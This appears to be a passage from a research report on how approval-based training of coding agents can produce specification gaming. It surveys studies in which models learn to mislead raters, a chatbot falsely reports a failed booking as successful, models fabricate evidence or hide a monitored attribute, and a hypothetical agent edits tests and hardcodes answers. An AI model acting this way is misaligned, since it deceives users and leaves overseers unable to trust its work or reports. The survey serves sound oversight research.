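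People often follow bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. They still did no worse than unaided people on questions the model got wrong, perhaps because many people would have missed those anyway. Explanations can do more damage. Kaufman and Murali found that low-quality explanations of code cut the odds of a correct judgement by 42% and raised programmers' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

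In other studies, reviewers deferred less to AI. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was wrong (21% of cases) or right (17%). With an AI assistant, the legal reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) generally outperformed both unaided people and the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

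Part of the difference may come from what the assistant shows. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), displays that included the model's verdict helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and did not lower it when the model was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without). A rating screen might therefore show the changed tests and the results for new dates, but leave out the critic's opinion of whether the agent cheated.

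A critic that improves overall detection could still make some exploits more successful. Suppose raters catch 45% of exploits unaided. A critic flags 60% of exploits, and raters act on 90% of its correct warnings, but they relax when it reports nothing and catch only 10% of the exploits it misses. Overall detection rises to 58%, but detection of an exploit that the critic never flags falls from 45% to 10%. With q at 0.9, that exploit would win 81% of its comparisons with honest runs, up from about 50%.

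Such blind spots are plausible when the same model writes and reviews the code, as at OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues have so far seen no sign that the reviewer is becoming less effective on Codex's work, but they have no direct way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. A developer could at least measure how much raters defer to the critic by giving them some runs with known exploits that the critic misses, and comparing how many they catch with and without its help.

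## Whether training on human approval produces convincing but wrong work

In theory, training on approval favours mistakes that raters often miss, so the work should become more convincing without becoming more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had raters judge the output of small language models from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. The models wrote single answers and short programs, so the results apply only indirectly to agents.

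### Reading questions and short programs

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

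Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments. The other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used none in the training. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, although problems had 34 tests on average. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule imitated the raters fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 between its verdicts and theirs. The correlation was 0.63 between one rater and another, and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and whether the programs were correct.

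| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness did not improve to match. It fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, according to the figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

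The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reading reward and by 18.3 points in programming. The detection rate therefore fell from about 70% to 52% in programming. In reading, it fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward and from 53% to 30% with the second, both below the 44% threshold from the theory section. These rates overstate detection, because an "unsure" answer counted as a rejection.

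Reduced effort does not explain why raters did worse. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs from the trained model, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result rests on only ten people, though nine of them made more mistakes on the trained model's programs.

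### How the programs became harder to check

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than the original model's. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

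In one example, both models got the problem wrong. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the trained model's program was more convincing. The original model's program had a clearly separated checking function, where a rater could easily find the error. The trained model's program used nested loops and many conditions, so raters tested it instead, and it passed every test they tried.

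This resembles the hardcoded date parser, which also passes the tests a rater is most likely to run. Unlike the parser, though, the trained programs don't appear to have contained stored answers. They seem to have handled simple inputs properly and failed on harder ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which for programming meant passing every test. Correctness then improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused most of the effect.

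### The critics' rerun

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original paper's code and reran one of its experiments. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that these experiments show it happening under standard training practices.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reading-task reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only part of the passage, because the software cut the text to 482 tokens and the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information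 to settle the question. In their own reproduction, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

For the rerun, they used the Chatbot Arena setting and made three changes:

1. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training.
2. They replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long inputs, with the newer Llama 3.1.
3. They rewrote the prompts, so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model had clearer instructions for judging evidence.

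Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment, and the gaming stopped. Reward and true accuracy now rose together.

Chandna and colleagues then shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming did not return. The missing text explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain the gaming. Either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, and the researchers did not test which.

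Their rerun is also limited because it covered only one of the three settings and included no human raters. They defined gaming as rising reward with falling accuracy, which would exclude a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat. Wen and colleagues would count such a model as misleading.

The programming task had milder problems. The software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

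### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate. People with little time cannot check a long passage for every answer they rate, and a reward model that did not see the passage was meant to imitate them. They said they had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

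The reply is persuasive about limited checking, because a rater with ten minutes and a 150-step trajectory judges most of the work without seeing the evidence. But even a hurried rater can look up one suspicious quotation, which a reward model cannot do if it never sees the passage. Judges in the earlier research that inspired this design also lacked the passage, but software marked which quotations were genuine.

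The reply is less convincing on why the model was not shown the passage. Raters' lack of time does not justify hiding it from the model, which usually had no honest way to earn a reward without the passage. The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary preference training does, because in this setup the reward model could not recognise a correct answer and the model being trained could seldom find one.

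The critique does not dispute that raters accepted more wrong outputs after training, so the human measurements still hold. The programming result is better supported than the reading result. The models trained on every test presumably worked under the same length limits, and if those limits were the main cause, their wrong programs should have misled raters about as often. There is therefore reasonable evidence that optimising against a weak check produces work that gets past people who check in a similar way, even for coding agents whose only reward comes from visible tests.

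### Training on users' ratings

Users' ratings are cheaper than those of paid raters, but users often see less of what an agent did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

One of their chatbots tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the tool call and tended to give a poor rating when told about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling users the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

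Williams and colleagues then filtered the training data. A second model discarded conversations that it classified as harmful, which stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot more often steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. A filter that catches crude exploits can therefore push training towards subtle ones, as can raters who catch only deleted tests.

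In another setting, a chatbot gave advice to people with personal problems. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Adding safety data to the training did little to prevent this, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

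This kind of targeting is less likely with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can use only tricks that work on most raters. An agent could still learn which tasks get careless reviews. If raters seldom check small configuration changes, for example, training could favour gaming only on those tasks, and an average detection rate would barely show it.

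These results are hard to translate into real-world rates because the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what each user would reward, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real users give them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-documented case with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

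OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

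The checks before release had a similar weakness. In a comparison test, a small group of users gave ratings and usage data that suggested they liked the model. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI had used people's immediate approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so the user test could not correct for flaws in that approval as a measure of quality.

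In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

People recognised the flattery problem within days because it was visible in the conversation. If an agent edits a date parser's tests instead of fixing how it handles time-zone offsets, users see nothing wrong until somebody enters an offset, and by then they may not connect the wrong time with the agent's work.

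### A coding agent trained on its users' responses

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes live training of Composer, the coding agent in Cursor's programming software. The company turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the agent, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours.

Cursor found two cases of gaming by its agent, Composer. In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so these calls were never penalized. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In the second, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. It asked more and more questions and edited less. Cursor's monitoring showed the drop in edits, and Cursor fixed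 the problem by changing the reward.

Both exploits came from how Cursor converted behaviour into rewards, so perfectly attentive users would not have prevented them. Neither exploit required users to believe anything false.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument works well for exploits that users notice, but barely applies to the rest. One of the company's measures of success is whether the agent's edits remain in the code. An unnoticed edit to a test also remains, so it would count as a success.

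Most of Composer's sessions are still short, and users usually respond within an hour. The team expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result. In the date parser example, though, the honest run looks worst when judged on its complete result.

### Ratings given after the outcome

If immediate approval is the problem, raters could wait until they have seen the consequences. *RLHS*, described earlier for its proposal to simulate these consequences, also tested the idea on chatbots that advised shoppers. Liang and colleagues, who ran the tests, compare two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified form they are

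$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the customer does in s, b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to s without seeing the conversation.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% convinced, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating. A simulator that is only 70% sure that the set is unsuitable values the purchase at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the honest answer rates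 higher. The simulator can be inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's claims do not influence its mistakes.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings of both kinds, then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. These people rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after (out of 5) | True utility | Regret |
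|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer could not have told from the immediate ratings which chatbot was better, but the later ratings and the customers' actual results were clearly better for the one trained with hindsight. This is good evidence that delayed ratings can remove an incentive to lie, at least when a single fact decides whether the advice was good.

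The delay helps less when people never discover the harm. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. The booking chatbot that discouraged travel might keep its rating for the same reason.

*RLHS* also cautions that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. Coding agents add another difficulty because they can change what a simulator would use to predict the outcome. If the simulator ran the date parser against the edited test file, it would report success. It would need the original tests or new dates, with correct answers from a source the agent could not alter. Waiting for real consequences avoids this problem, but a fault in handling offsets might take months to appear.

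### What happened when models replaced the raters

No published experiment, including those from 2026, appears to have trained an agent on people's preferences between long runs and measured how much specification gaming resulted. Several recent experiments come closer by using language models as judges or listeners.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A control model trained on the true answers showed no such inflation. A panel of three other models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

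Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without written reasoning. When the models could reason in writing, they got about 76% to 88% of the problems right before training, and the gap between acceptance and correctness was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap was small partly because it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Like the reading task, this result suggests that approval is least reliable as a reward on work that the model cannot yet do properly.

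When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Human raters could try something similar. For the test edit, they could work out the right time for an offset date before seeing the value the agent put in the test. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people, and it would not work for tasks that raters can't do themselves.

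A critic can also help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In a second version, the model also played a critic that earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

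In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its criticisms to 150 words or fewer. They name coding agents' trajectories as a possible use, but a fault that depends on two steps that are far apart might be hard to explain in so few words.

Being harder to convince does not necessarily protect a judge. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model to persuade a simulated listener over three rounds, for example as a prosecutor addressing a juror, and rewarded it according to how far the listener's belief moved. Training increased the model's use of dishonest strategies, including fabricated evidence, and the increase was larger when the listener was harder to persuade. Raters who demand more proof may therefore also need a way to check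 that the proof is real.

A judge can also distort an agent's development when nobody is training the underlying model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that repeatedly revised an agent found phrases that the judge scored highly. The agent's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its work did not improve to match. Six rounds of rewriting another judge's instructions failed to fix that judge.

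### From a single answer to 150 steps

The effect could be stronger in long runs. Raters in the programming experiment had ten minutes for a program of perhaps 40 lines, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. A rater with ten minutes for the date-parser trajectory would have four seconds per step. An agent can also mislead raters by changing the tests, which a program in that experiment could not do. Agents already edit tests, so training would only need to reward them for it.

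But long runs also provide fewer and less specific judgments for training. Williams and colleagues found that training over as many as ten steps became unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. They attributed this to their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improved.

Methods have since improved, at least for automatic rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses tasks with many tool calls, reports gaming in 13.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's runs and 0.6% of runs by a model without the same reinforcement learning. That training did not use human preferences, so the comparison shows only that reinforcement learning can be associated with more gaming in multi-step work. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, still lists the reliability of model judges under sustained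 training as an open problem.

A trajectory can also give raters evidence that is missing from a finished answer. The simulated users believed the booking chatbot because they couldn't see the failed tool call, but a rater with the full record could find it. Reading the agent's reasoning might help less. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An agent that edits a test may give a similarly plausible reason.

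The direction of the effect therefore probably carries over to long runs, but its size could be very different. Developers could measure the size by repeating the programming experiment with agents. They would give raters runs from before and after preference training, on tasks that both versions had failed or gamed, and use hidden tests and protected logs to check what each run actually did. Reading two runs for each of 250 tasks, at half an hour per run, would take 250 hours and cost about $5,000 at $20 an hour.

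## Rating each step compared with rating the whole run

A rater giving episode-level feedback on a date-parser run gives one verdict on all 150 steps, while a rater giving step-level feedback judges each step separately. Feedback on the Atari clips, which covered a second or two of play, fell between the two.

If a rater notices the test edit and rejects the whole run, the rejection also counts against the steps that properly repaired the day-first dates. Training the reward model to penalize step 97 specifically then takes many such verdicts. A rater who judges each step can reject step 97 and approve the repairs, and can do so before seeing that all 40 tests pass, so the passing tests have less influence on the verdict.

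Rating each step takes longer, however. At 30 seconds per step, a 150-step run takes 75 minutes to rate, and an hour per run already looked expensive for expert annotators. False alarms also accumulate, since a rater who wrongly faults 1% of sound steps will fault at least one step in 78% of honest 150-step runs.

In some gaming, such as the repeated selection in *BAITBENCH*'s coin-flip task, no single step is one that a rater would reject. After the silent task substitution at step 27, the agent does competent work on the other two formats, so there is no later step for a rater to mark down for the missing offsets.

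Checking every step may also make people less inclined to check the whole run. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) reports a user study in which a step-by-step display made people more confident in checking an AI's work. One participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step.

No published experiment appears to have had people rate gamed agent runs both step by step and as a whole. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback.

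### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Software can check the final answer to a school mathematics problem, but a wrong argument sometimes leads to a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened under different kinds of training. In one example, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer to a problem about face masks.

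| Model first learned from | Reward during further training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Final answer right or wrong | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Thousands of human solutions | Reward model trained on human step ratings | 12.9% | 3.8% |

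Rewarding only the final answer produced the most faulty reasoning by far. But step ratings did no better than a reward model trained on final answers when both models had started from human solutions, which already show good step-by-step reasoning.

The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on final answers, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In specification gaming, by contrast, a wrong step such as editing a test makes a pass more likely, so training on test results pushes a reward model toward approving the edit.

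The raters also found faults harder to judge when the answer was right. On problems that the model usually got wrong, they agreed almost perfectly about the first faulty step, with a kappa of 0.915. On solutions with right answers, kappa was only 0.34 for whether the reasoning contained any fault. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if it counted only solutions that both raters faulted, and 22.8% if it counted those that at least one did. The raters had been carefully chosen, with only 21 of 91 candidates passing the entry test. A rater who sees 40 passing tests has similar difficulty judging whether the work behind them is faulty.

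In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. They used reward models to pick the best of many attempted solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

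The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using their best reward model in place of human raters. Training on its verdicts on whole solutions worked better than training on final-answer checks, probably because the reward model rejected right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Training on its verdicts on individual steps worked better still. Some of the benefit therefore comes from judging the reasoning at all, which an episode-level rater can do by reading the run, and the rest comes from identifying where the reasoning went wrong.

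Lightman and colleagues' raters did less work than you might expect from the number of labels, because they stopped at the first mistake in each solution. When the answer isn't known, a rater has to look for that mistake anyway before declaring a solution correct, so marking its position adds little work. But the solutions averaged only about 11 labelled steps, and the first mistake in a long run may not matter, because coding agents often make mistakes and then repair them.

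Showing raters wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly also reduced the number of labels needed. In the smaller experiments, a similar selection rule made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. For coding agents, a developer could show raters runs that the reward model scores highly but that fail hidden tests.

Neither project tested whether step ratings withstand an agent that can act on its environment. Lightman and colleagues also did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

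### How much a result reveals about an early step

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives a mathematical reason why final results are a poor guide to early steps. Suppose a good step and a bad one lead to different situations, and write Δ² for the size of that statistical difference. Each later step blurs it, leaving at most a fraction η. After d more steps, telling the good step from the bad one takes at least roughly

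$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

labelled runs. With Emadi's example values of η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the date parser would need the following numbers:

| Step to be judged | Label on the final result only | Label every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (drops the offsets) | 4.2 million runs | 110 runs |
| 97 (edits the tests) | 2,700 runs | 14 runs |
| 112 (hardcodes the answers) | 550 runs | 39 runs |

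A label every 25 steps recovers most of the information lost by labelling only the final result, because the signal only has to remain detectable until the next label. With 1,000 labelled runs, final results can provide information about at most the last 44 steps, so a 150-step run needs at least three labels before the final one. Even spacing is best if every step weakens the signal equally. If some stretches weaken it faster, the labels should be closer together there.

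Running the same task many more times doesn't help much. If the results of repeated runs from one starting point have a correlation of 0.2, any number of them gives at most as much information as five independent runs.

At each checkpoint, raters have to judge the state of the work. A rater who judges only the action at step 100 may see an ordinary test run and miss a bad edit made three steps earlier. The rater can find that edit by checking whether the project is still sound.

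The values of η and Δ² are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for coding agents. The theory also fits a test edit less well than it fits mistakes that later work can mask or undo, because an edited test file stays edited and its effect on the result needn't fade. The larger problem, as with the robot hand, is that more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the edit.

### Adding up the verdicts

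The usual way to combine step ratings into a reward for the run is to add them. If a rater takes 2 points off for the test edit but gives 0.1 for each step that looks diligent, such as rerunning the tests, the agent can cancel the penalty with twenty extra reruns.

This kind of exploit is a known problem with automatic step scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that whole-run rewards give less guidance but make training more stable, while step rewards can reinforce trivial patterns. One remedy they describe is to reward the change in score from one step to the next, up to a cap, which discourages repetition. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better.

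Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the step probabilities, scoring each solution by the estimated probability that every step was right. Suppose a reward model gives each sound step of the date parser a 99% chance of being right and the test edit a 10% chance. Over 150 steps, the average barely differs, at 0.990 for a sound run and 0.984 for the gamed one, but the product is 0.22 for the sound run and 0.02 for the gamed one.

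Multiplying step scores can give a much weaker learning signal in training than adding them. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, Emadi calculates that the signal from the product is about 0.6% as strong as the signal from the sum. He suggests starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the agent improves. A developer worried about gaming could also keep the sum but make the penalty for editing a test too large for routine steps to offset.

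### Whether people can find the faulty step

All of this assumes that raters can tell which step went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested that assumption on ordinary failures of coding agents. For each of 47 failed runs, they restarted the agent about 331 times in total, from many points in the run, and counted how often it succeeded. They defined the decisive interval as the stretch, often a single step, in which the chance of success fell the most, and the point of no return as the point at which they could be confident that this chance had dropped below 15%.

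A human annotator with a software background then read 40 runs, 30 failed and ten successful, without knowing which was which. The annotator found a mistake in 23 of the failed runs and in one of the successful ones, a detection rate of 77% with a false alarm rate of 10%. The positions of the 23 labels were much less accurate:

| Where the annotator put the first mistake | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive interval | 3 |
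| Inside it | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |

This annotator was much better at recognising a failed run than at finding where the agent had lost it. Training on such labels would often penalise a step the agent took after the task was already lost. The study had only one human annotator, so others might do better or worse, but language models were no better at finding where a run was lost. Four AI judges gave 188 answers on the failed runs, and seven of those answers fell inside the decisive interval.

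The decisive step was usually hard to recognise because it looked harmless. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, often as the agent settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. In one run, a file search at step 6 led to the wrong part of the code, and the agent's measured chance of success fell from 28% to zero. Readers tend to notice a wrong idea later, when the agent acts on it.

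In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so there was no single faulty step to find. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their own method, it picked the exact same step only 28% of the time. A rater who must name one faulty step in a run like this will produce a label that looks more precise than it is.

The test edit should be easier to locate, since changing the expected values is itself the misconduct. Restarting the agent would be a poor way to find it, because if the edited tests defined success, the chance of success would rise at step 97. The silent task substitution looks more like Shen and colleagues' failures, because the agent makes a quiet decision at step 27 and the consequences appear much later.

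### Cheaper sources of step labels

People could check a model's step labels instead of writing their own. For *Counsel*, three data scientists with over ten years' experience reviewed the steps that language models had flagged as errors. They accepted the best model's error locations about 88% of the time and its explanations about 65%. They agreed well with one another, scoring 0.78 on a scale similar to kappa. Reviewing a run took 20 to 30 minutes, whereas earlier researchers had needed about two hours to annotate a coding run from scratch.

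The annotators saved much of the time by reviewing only flagged steps and not looking for errors that the models had missed. The 88% therefore measures how often a flag was right, not the share of errors the models found. A test edit that no model flagged would have gone into the training data as an acceptable step.

Another source of labels is a supervisor stepping in to correct an agent. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) treats each intervention as a label on the decision that caused it. The agents in the study tended to ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one matched the request. The researchers used the labels to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that preceded these questions. Adjusting that pattern replaced 72% to 100% of the needless questions in new examples with correct actions, depending on the model.

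The interventions came from a program that knew the right answer and imitated a human supervisor, although human annotators closely agreed with its verdicts. The tasks were also tiny, each with a one-line request and three items to choose from. Real interventions would take little extra work to collect, but people intervene only when they notice something, so a supervisor who misses the test edit at step 97 would leave no label there.

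### Approval without later rewards

Even a correct step label may not stop an agent from gaming if a later reward outweighs it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the reward for a step plus everything it earns afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step t, the two methods maximise

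$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

Here rᴵ is any immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn to plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step of the plan makes sense.

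Suppose that passing all 40 tests at the end earns 3 points and that leaving the test file alone earns nothing. The test edit would then be worth:

| Overseer's view of the edit | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the tampering | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Mistakes it for a routine correction | +1 | +3 | +4 | +1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the edit even when the overseer objects. MONA discourages it in that case, but reinforces it when the overseer is fooled.

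Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a Gemini model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made the second step trivial. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on independent tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA's better result didn't depend on anyone detecting the trick.

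In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to signal nationality this way, and scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

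These tasks had only two steps. A longer test used a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The agent learned to do this when it was trained to maximize reward over many steps, but not when it was trained with MONA.

The method doesn't stop gaming that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that hardcodes the expected test outputs, as happens with the date parser at step 112. If the immediate reward depends on a test run, the agent is rewarded for hardcoding right away. The agent also has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is, since approval is now its main source of reward. To stop the silent task substitution, the overseer would have to refuse approval when the agent stops work without handling the offsets.

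Training this way also limits performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value in advance. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. As of January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought better monitoring was enough.

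It is hard to tell whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers may be tempted to replace the overseer's judgement with results. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), step-level reward models for agents have to estimate correctness from eventual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task by basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary, and the hidden code came back.

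This seems to conflict with *RLHS*, where hindsight ratings produced better chatbots than immediate ones. But those chatbots couldn't alter the evidence used to judge them, whereas a coding agent can edit its own tests.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. For the date parser, even one changed test value may be too large a step, since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

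## Cheap ratings combined with rare deep audits

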